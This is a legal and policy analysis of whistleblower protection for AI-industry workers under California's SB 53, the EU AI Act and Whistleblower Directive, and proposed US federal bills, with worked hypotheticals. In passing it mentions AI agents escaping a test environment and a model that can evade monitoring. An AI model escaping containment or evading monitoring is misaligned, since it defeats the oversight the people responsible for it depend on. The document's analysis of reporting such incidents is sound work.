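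According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Many people who work in security use this setting routinely, though OpenAI may see it as a sign of concealment. The deleted messages can no longer show whether the researchers revealed a secret, which hurts the researchers as much as it hurts OpenAI.

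Even if Balesni's account of the call is accurate, it might not establish retaliation under SB 53, because the act does not protect reports to outside safety organisations. Punishing an employee for an unauthorised conversation with independent experts therefore does not necessarily violate the act, even though those experts may understand the danger better than any official. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to a manager or executive and could show that this report contributed to their dismissal.

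They warned in their letter that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. Both statements could be true, but employees deciding whether to call an outside expert will probably give more weight to what happened to their colleagues than to the company's policy.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked exactly what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. The letter cannot compel the company to produce its records or shift the burden of proof to it, as a court hearing a retaliation claim can.

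## The European Union's rules

The European Union protects many of the people California leaves out, including contractors. Its AI Act (2024) protects whistleblowers through a single sentence in Article 87, which applies an older, more general law, the Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), to anyone who reports an infringement of the act.

The AI Act's rules for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. A company that puts such a model on the EU market is its "provider", even if it has no office in Europe. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.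 In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a violation an employee could report.

### When protection began

Protection for reports of AI Act violations began on 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets earlier or later starting dates for some parts of the act, but not for Article 87, so the general date applies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took the same view in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission warned that until August confidentiality would be a whistleblower's main safeguard, unless the report also concerned a field that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

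In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is itself a product safety law. The argument now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change this date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and the original wording of Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces.

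The Omnibus affected what some workers can report by postponing the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a worker who finds that such a system fails those requirements usually has no violation to report. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

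A worker also depends on national law, because a directive requires member states to pass laws and does not normally bind private employers directly. All member states had passed whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but the Commission reported faults in several of them in 2024, including in the subjects they covered. A state whose law lists those subjects may need to add the AI Act. A worker there could argue that Article 87 already fills the gap, since the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, but relying on that argument would be risky.

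### Who can report

The Directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. Former workers are also protected, even if they report only after leaving.

Protection extends to relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report, and to "facilitators", people who help the reporter in confidence. A colleague who helps an engineer find the right test log is a facilitator. Koivula and Koch note that only individuals qualify, so a charity that advises her would not count.

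The Directive also protects a company that the reporter owns or works for, which could help firms that evaluate AI models. Suppose an analyst at a Berlin testing firm tells the authorities that a developer misdescribed the firm's work, and the developer cancels the firm's contract in response. The Directive forbids retaliating by cancelling a contract for services early or by blacklisting. If the contract expires and the developer chooses another firm, retaliation will be much harder to establish.

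### A danger that breaks no rule

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including likely future breaches and attempts to conceal breaches. Conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. To be protected, reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns such a breach. Unlike SB 53, the Directive does not separately protect reports of dangers that break no rule.

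The broad duties in Article 55 narrow this gap. A researcher who thinks her company's safeguards are too weak can argue that the company has violated the article by failing to reduce a systemic risk, even if it follows its own framework. The risk does not have to meet SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage.

The gap is wider before a model reaches the market. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before release, and Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a worker can safely report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. An engineer who saw agents escape during a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might therefore struggle to identify a breach of the act. She would have a better case if the agents ran on a model already on the market, or if the escape exposed a failure to protect such a model.

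National law may go further than the Directive. France, for instance, protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Telling the company, the authorities or the public

A worker can report to her company, to the authorities, or to both at once. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

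The Directive also protects some disclosures to journalists or the public, which SB 53 does not expressly protect. A worker may go public in any of these situations:

- she has reported to the authorities, either first or after telling her company, and they have not taken appropriate action in time;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the violation may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as irreversible damage;
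- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because an official is colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough for the first situation. Article 15 of the Directive is stricter, because a worker who has reported only to her employer must also report to the authorities before she can rely on a failure to act. Member states have implemented these conditions differently, so she would be wise to get advice before contacting the press.

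A researcher has a good argument for speaking publicly at once if she knows that her company will breach its duty to reduce systemic risk by releasing a model tomorrow that can help a novice make a nerve agent. If she instead knows that the company exaggerated the length of a completed test, she should normally report to the authorities and wait, because nothing irreversible is about to happen.

### Confidentiality and the burden of proof

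The people who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone else without her explicit consent. The main exception allows disclosure when the law requires it for an investigation or court case, and the authorities must normally warn her first. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected from retaliation if the company later identifies her.

A whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed that she had to disclose the information to reveal a breach. This protection does not excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the evidence, such as hacking into a colleague's account, or override the confidentiality of lawyers' communications with their clients.

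A reporter who goes to court over retaliation must show only that she made a protected report and suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must presume that the company acted because of the report, and the company must prove that it had justified reasons. The Directive sets no time limit on this presumption, whereas California presumes retaliation only for some reports and only for 90 days.

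California is tougher on employers at the next stage, requiring them to justify their decision by clear and convincing evidence. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, but it forbids contracts that waive a reporter's rights, including agreements signed in advance to settle disputes by private arbitration. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

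The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched its own whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people may use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of these models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. AIWI says this includes people outside the EU.

A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox. Pingen reports that she should receive an acknowledgement within seven working days and learn within fourteen whether the Office can handle her case. The Office promises that within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it will tell her what it has done.

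According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The group advised the Commission on the channel and is broadly enthusiastic about it, but acknowledges that it cannot verify these safeguards in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the channel or what came of their reports.

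Even perfect encryption cannot keep a whistleblower anonymous if her evidence reveals who she is. The AI Office could lower this risk by asking the company for a wide range of test records instead of only the log she described in her report.

The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as possible violations of the act. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may therefore have no protection from dismissal, even if the report gets a careful hearing.

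Article 6 of the Directive protects people who report to the relevant EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch advised that reporting a real violation to a national authority would probably give stronger protection than reporting it straight to the EU, an understandable caution because national laws vary. But for general-purpose models, only the Commission can enforce the rules, so a national authority would have to pass the report on anyway.

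People without a professional connection to a provider can complain about AI systems through a separate tool, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

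The safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and lists signs that a company has one. These include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, acting on reports made through internal channels, and not retaliating against workers who, on reasonable grounds, give the authorities information about systemic risks. The last of these applies to information about risks as well as violations, so it includes some reports that the Directive does not cover.

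The code gives workers little they can enforce. An earlier draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment, but the final code presents it as one example of a healthy culture. A dismissed researcher could cite the code as evidence that her company had ignored its own promises, but she would still need a claim under national law. The AI Office can monitor whether signatories follow the code, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

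### Fines for misleading the Commission

The AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's general ban on false safety statements. Its closest rule applies when the Commission uses Article 91 to require documents or other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the provider's answer is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", Article 101 allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

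Article 101's rule on answers covers incomplete ones, so it deals with omissions better than SB 53 does. If the Commission asks for all results from a model's cyberattack tests and the provider leaves out the worst one, the Commission can fine the provider even if every figure in the answer is correct. The rule would not apply to the same omission in a blog post, though the post might breach consumer law.

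The Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so carelessness is enough, much as it is under SB 53. The main difference is that the Commission has to prove fault, whereas a developer in California probably has to prove that it qualifies for the good-faith exemption.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault even if its management did not know about the breach. If the court applied the same reasoning here, a provider could not defend itself by showing that its lawyers believed the answer they wrote while its engineers knew it was wrong. The AI Act already makes the provider fully responsible for what its lawyers submit.

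The Commission has used a similar rule in merger cases. In 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, so an employee could have corrected the statement two years before the announcement.

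### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's power to impose these fines on model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model. SB 53 does not give California these powers to inspect and restrict models.

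The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

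Outsiders are unlikely to see the companies' answers, so an employee who helped prepare a false one may be the only person able to report it to the AI Office. Such help matters more because the Office has limited staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although a panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the Office. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models as such.

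Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* also give the provider access to the Commission's file but protect confidential information. Without that protection, a whistleblower's employer might see her report in the file. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

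### Two contractors and one misleading report

Suppose a San Francisco developer tells the AI Office, in reply to a request, that outside testers spent three weeks trying to make the final version of its model carry out cyberattacks. It repeats the claim in its published transparency report. In fact, the only outside testers were two freelancers, one in Paris and one in San Francisco, who had four days with an earlier version. Both know what the reply says because a manager sent them a draft to check. In October 2026, each sends the AI Office a copy of her confidential test log. The developer identifies them and ends both contracts two months early.

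| | Paris contractor | San Francisco contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Can she use the AI Office's tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law forbid the cancellation? | Yes, if French law applies | Probably not, unless she is legally an employee |
| Who must explain the cancellation in court? | The developer | She has no clear claim to bring |
| May she send the test log to the AI Office? | Yes, if she reasonably thinks it necessary | Risky under trade secret law |
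| May she go to the press? | If the AI Office does not act in time, or the danger is imminent | No express protection |

The Paris contractor's protection may depend on which law governs her contract. AIWI says that the Directive's protection from retaliation applies to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch agree, but add that someone based in the EU under a non-EU contract is also covered. For an employee, EU rules generally preserve the mandatory protections of the country where she works, whichever law her contract specifies. A freelancer has no such general guarantee. If her contract specified Californian law, she would have to persuade a court that France's whistleblower rules still apply, so the clause is worth checking before she reports.

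The San Francisco contractor gets the AI Office's promise of confidentiality but none of the Directive's protection from retaliation, and California's whistleblower provisions exclude contractors. Sending the log to Brussels also risks a trade-secret claim, because the federal immunity covers disclosures to American officials and does not mention foreign ones. She would be safer sending it to California's Attorney General, who can act because the false claim also appears in the published transparency report.

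Their evidence is equally useful to the authorities. If the developer was at least negligent, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the reply, while California could seek up to $1 million for the published claim. Anonymity would have given either woman little protection, since the developer had only two outside testers to suspect.

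## Proposed US federal protections

No federal law specifically protects workers who report dangers from AI. A safety researcher can use the federal securities laws only if the problem she reports also involves deceiving investors. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill now before Congress, would cover contractors in every state.

Members of Congress and at least one developer have also drafted broader frontier AI laws. Some would override state disclosure rules, so breaking those rules might no longer be a violation that workers in California can report.

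### What a worker could report

The bill protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", even if they turn out to be wrong.

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or otherwise. An engineer who finds that a supplier's laptops can download her company's model weights could report this before anyone has stolen anything, and without estimating how much harm a thief might do. The technology must be roughly state of the art at the time, so a model that led the field eighteen months earlier might not qualify, even if it could still help a terrorist. The definition concerns people acquiring a model, so it probably does not cover agents that escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

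An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. A worker could therefore report that a model might disable one hospital's computers and kill ten patients, a danger too small for SB 53 to cover.

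The definition does not cover violations of state law. The false claim about the abandoned biological weapons trial, for example, violates SB 53, a state law. To use the federal bill, the engineer who reported it would have to argue that the claim also broke a federal law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, or that the company was ignoring a danger. The second argument would be hard to make because nobody finished the trial that might have revealed the danger.

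In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it by adding violations of state AI laws to the list. The gap would do little harm to the engineer, who could still sue under California's Labor Code because the bill has no clause displacing state law. It would matter more to a contractor, whom the Labor Code does not protect.

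### Who could report, and to whom

The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker or contractor, with no minimum revenue or computing power, so its protections could reach beyond AI companies. For example, a nurse who warned that her hospital's diagnostic software was missing tumours could qualify. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as covering people who work for AI companies.

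The bill covers employees and independent contractors, current and former, whatever their job, so a sales manager or a freelance red-teamer would have the same rights as the head of safety. The ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment", so a company could not punish a former researcher for reporting by withholding benefits it still owed her.

The bill gives less protection to the staff of outside evaluation organisations. A researcher at one of these might discover that a developer had published only the flattering results of her tests. If she reported this, the developer could cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues point out that the developer is not her employer under the bill, because she works for the evaluator, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. The evaluator could not dismiss her for the report, because the bill does not require the violation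 to be her employer's. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and forbidding retaliation by any company that can influence the person's work through a contract.

Under the bill, a worker could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. A researcher who reported a danger to the legal department would therefore be better protected than under SB 53, which requires the colleague who receives the report to be a covered employee. The bill does not require the agency to be federal, so a worker could argue that California's Attorney General qualifies. Gitau and colleagues think Congress should name state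 officials explicitly.

Journalists and outside safety organisations are not on the list. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so someone who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence could lose protection.

### A danger that no law forbids

Sayidali and colleagues observe that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the AI workers who spoke out in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The bill's second kind of AI violation is meant to protect such workers, but the words "failure to appropriately respond" make it less useful than it looks.

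The developer in the earlier example disclosed that its new model could evade monitoring, but released it with modest safeguards. California law would protect a safety researcher who warned that the safeguards would fail, but not a sales manager who gave the same warning. Under the federal bill, their jobs would not matter, but both would need reason to believe that the company's response was inadequate, and the company would point to its safeguards. The researcher could answer with test results, while the sales manager might have only her colleagues' opinions.

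Gitau and colleagues call this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the failure to deal with it, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic one. They somewhat overstate the worker's burden, because the bill protects reports of conduct that a worker *reasonably believes* is an AI violation. She would not have to prove that the response was inadequate.

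The problem is worse for early warnings. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. She tells her manager that afternoon, and he dismisses her on Tuesday. On a literal reading, there was no failure for her to report, because nobody had yet had a chance to respond. If the company planned to release the model that week, she could argue that the plan was already a failure, but this argument would not help her if the release was six months away. SB 53 does not require a failure, so it would protect her if she was a covered employee.

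Congress could delete the condition, as Gitau and colleagues propose, without protecting vague complaints, because a worker would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was substantial and specific. The condition might discourage lawsuits by workers who merely disagree with a sensible decision. But even without it, the bill would only stop the company from punishing a worker for objecting to its safeguards, and would not let her or a judge choose them.

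### From the Labor Department to federal court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the US Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the procedures of a law that protects aviation whistleblowers, including its rules on proof. As in California, the worker would only have to show that her report contributed to the punishment before the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

A worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith.

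Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill sets no deadline for this complaint, so the aviation law's 90-day deadline would probably apply. The six-year limit that Legal 500 mentions applies to the lawsuit. If a company ended a red-teamer's contract on 1 March, she would have until 30 May to complain. If she filed on the last day, she could go to court after 26 November. If she relied on the six-year limit and first consulted a lawyer in the summer, she might already be too late to bring a case.

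The bill's deadline for suing is unclear. It bars a suit brought more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. Read literally, this ends a claim when the earlier of the two limits expires. Gitau and colleagues read it as allowing suits until the later one. The bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if every claim ended after six, so their reading may well be what the drafters intended.

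The bill expressly applies the aviation law's burdens of proof only to complaints before the Labor Department, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies them to lawsuits as well. A judge would probably apply them to lawsuits under this bill too, but an employer could argue for a stricter test. Adding one sentence to the bill would prevent that argument.

### What a worker could win

A worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add other suitable remedies. Under California law, she could recover only her actual loss.

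The value of double back pay depends on whether equity counts as pay. The engineer in the earlier example earned $400,000 a year in salary and $1.2 million a year in equity, and was out of work for six months. If both count, she would receive $1.6 million. If only her salary counts, she would receive $400,000 and might recover her $600,000 in lost equity as ordinary damages, for a total of $1 million. Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and want the bill to mention equity expressly.

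They also ask for relief while a case is pending. Under the aviation procedures, the Labor Department can already order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. Federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an early order, so a clearer rule would still be useful.

Under the bill, workers could not waive their rights by contract, and companies could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. The bill goes further than SB 53, which leaves compulsory arbitration in place.

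### Other proposed changes

The bill would let a worker ignore a promise never to contact regulators, but would not penalise the company for asking for that promise. Gitau and colleagues propose forbidding companies from impeding or discouraging reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 already does for reports about securities. The table lists their other main proposals.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
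|---|---|---|
| Penalties for retaliation | None beyond what the worker recovers | Up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation for organisations and $10,000 for individuals, plus criminal penalties |
| Timing | No presumption of retaliation | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Not expressly protected | Protect the refusal |
| Helping a colleague to report | Not expressly protected | Protect lawful help |
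| Immigration status | Not mentioned | Forbid retaliation that affects a worker's visa |
| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protect it if other reports failed or would be futile, or if a serious danger is imminent |

The penalty would make the largest difference. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $50 million for each violation, compared with the $10,000 maximum in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The visa proposal reflects the added pressure on researchers who could lose their right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. A threat to withdraw a researcher's visa sponsorship might already count as retaliation under the bill's general wording, but she would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

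Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting process or tell workers about their rights. It also offers no rewards to whistleblowers. Legal 500 notes that people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive rewards under a separate law, the False Claims Act. That might help someone whose employer lied about its tests to win a government contract.

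### Progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, along with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

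Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral to committee as the latest action.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without debate or a recorded vote unless any senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, but did not name an objector or give a reason for the failure.

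Nobody appears to have published a detailed case against the bill. The closest is the letter about SB 53, in which trade associations objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and asked for clear limits on what workers could report. Their objection is weaker here because the bill covers every industry that uses AI. The case for clear limits is stronger, since an employer that has never trained a model could face a dispute over whether it responded "appropriately" to a danger from software it had bought. That is a further reason to delete the phrase. Employers may also dislike double back pay and the ban on compulsory arbitration, both of which would make claims more expensive to defend.

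Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will then have to reintroduce this one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate. Grassley will therefore no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, but half of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so it may fare at least as well under the new majority.

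### Competing federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026, would set broader national rules for frontier AI. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Her version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

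These duties would give workers more violations to report. For example, an employee who learned that her company had hidden an escape by its AI agents could report a breach of federal law. But the account of the revision does not mention whistleblowers or false statements. Anyone assessing the next published text should check whether it forbids retaliation, whether it covers contractors, and whether any ban on false statements applies to careless errors as well as lies.

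Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the US Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. An evaluator's employee could cite this legal duty if a developer pressed her firm to stay quiet, but Baker Botts' summary does not specify whether the whistleblower clause would protect her.

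Anthropic's draft builds on a policy framework the company published in June 2026. The draft applies to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which can violate SB 53's ban on false statements without owing a penalty. Baker Botts does not mention a ban on false statements in the draft.

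Existing federal law would fill part of that gap. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a developer that lied in an incident report to the Commerce Department would break federal law even if the new act did not ban false statements. The existing law does not cover careless errors, and a false claim in a blog post would not normally count as a statement to the government.

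Senators were negotiating another draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care could help whistleblowers a good deal. If a company had to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, a researcher who thought its safeguards were reckless could report a violation of federal law as well as a danger.

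### California's November recommendations

California is considering changes that would partly overlap with the federal bill. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) describes them as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight through safety standards, ongoing supervision of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. CalMatters reported that the recommendations include whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees.

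That change would remove the largest weakness in California's protections. A freelance red-teamer in San Francisco could report a false safety claim without having to persuade a court that she was an employee. She would still need to know whether the legislature had extended both state protections to her or only the one for violations of law.

The recommendations have no legal force. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide whether to sign any resulting bill. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

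| Measure | Status | Whistleblower protection | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Law, in force | Employees, with extra protection for covered employees | They are state law |
| California's November recommendations | Recommendations only | Would add contractors and former employees | Would strengthen California's law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in both chambers | Employees and contractors, current and former | No override |
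| FRONTIER Act | House bill; revision in progress | Not mentioned in accounts of the revision | The revision would override only less strict laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Yes, scope not public | Would override some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Draft under negotiation in September | Not reported | Would override state AI laws |

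### What preemption would do to a worker's report

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could weaken whistleblower protection even if no whistleblower statute changed. For example, a finance employee in San Francisco who learns that her company missed SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident can report this today under section 1102.5. If Congress overrode the duty to report incidents without replacing it, section 1102.5 would still exist, but she would have no violation to report.

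The National Whistleblower Center and nine other organisations warned congressional leaders in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that preemption would leave workers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They also feared that workers would lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law. Individual signatories included the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Todor Markov.

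The coalition supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but refuses to accept it in exchange for preemption. This position is sound if Congress offers only whistleblower protection, since the bill covers violations of federal law and few federal laws deal with frontier AI. It is less convincing against a law that replaces the state duties with equally strict national ones, and the coalition accepts in its letter that Congress may enact such duties. Developers reasonably complain about having to follow several sets of state rules with different penalties and audit requirements.

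A federal law with equivalent duties would automatically preserve much of California's protection. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state law, so the finance employee could report a missed federal deadline in the same way. Workers in other states might be less protected. Texas, for instance, has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, so a worker there would need the federal bill for protection.

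Whether section 1107.1 survived would depend on how Congress worded the override. Its protection for danger reports uses definitions in the Labor Code and could survive a clause that displaced only disclosure duties. A clause that displaced every state law "relating to" frontier AI would probably displace it.

The table applies these possibilities to three employees of a large frontier developer in California. Each makes a report to the US Attorney General. The sales manager reports a false claim about completed safety tests. The researcher is a covered employee.

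| What Congress does | Finance employee reports a missed incident deadline | Sales manager reports a false safety claim | Researcher reports a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Overrides state AI duties without replacing them | Not protected | Only if the claim breaks another law | Only if section 1107.1 survives |
| Does the same but passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Only if the company also left a danger unaddressed | Only if the claim breaks another law or the company left a danger unaddressed | Protected if the company's response seems inadequate or section 1107.1 survives |
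| Replaces state duties with equivalent federal ones | Protected | Protected if the federal law also bans false claims | Only if section 1107.1 survives |
| Replaces the duties and passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected | Protected if the federal law also bans false claims | Protected if the company's response seems inadequate or section 1107.1 survives |

SB 53's ban on false statements needs a federal equivalent, as the sales manager's case shows. A national law could require all the documents that SB 53 does and still leave her with nothing to report if it did not also require them to be true. Consumer protection law might help, but only if the claim mattered to the company's customers.

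Trahan's plan to override only less strict state laws would avoid some of these losses, but its effect would depend on how "less strict" is interpreted. If courts compared whole laws, a federal act with compulsory audits might count as stricter than SB 53 and displace all of it, including its ban on false statements, even if the federal act had no such ban. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California's ban would survive. Congress could resolve this ambiguity by listing the state provisions it meant to keep.

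## What reports by insiders have achieved

Whistleblower laws are useful only if reports change what companies or governments do. AI industry insiders have drawn a great deal of attention by speaking in public, which American law barely protects, but the confidential reports it does protect have had almost no publicly visible results.

People use the word "whistleblower" for four different acts:

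- A confidential report to an authority, such as a call to California's Attorney General. It has the strongest legal protection, and the public may never hear of it.
- An internal complaint to a manager or through the company's own reporting channel. California protects it if it concerns a violation of law or, for covered employees, a catastrophic danger.
- Testimony to a legislature or a court. The witness speaks on the record and may commit a crime by lying.
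- Public criticism after leaving. A former employee has no job to lose, but the company may sue her for revealing secrets.

The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements is the only well-known confidential report about a frontier developer, and the public knows of it because someone leaked it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, although less than two weeks earlier the company had dropped its threat to cancel former employees' equity.

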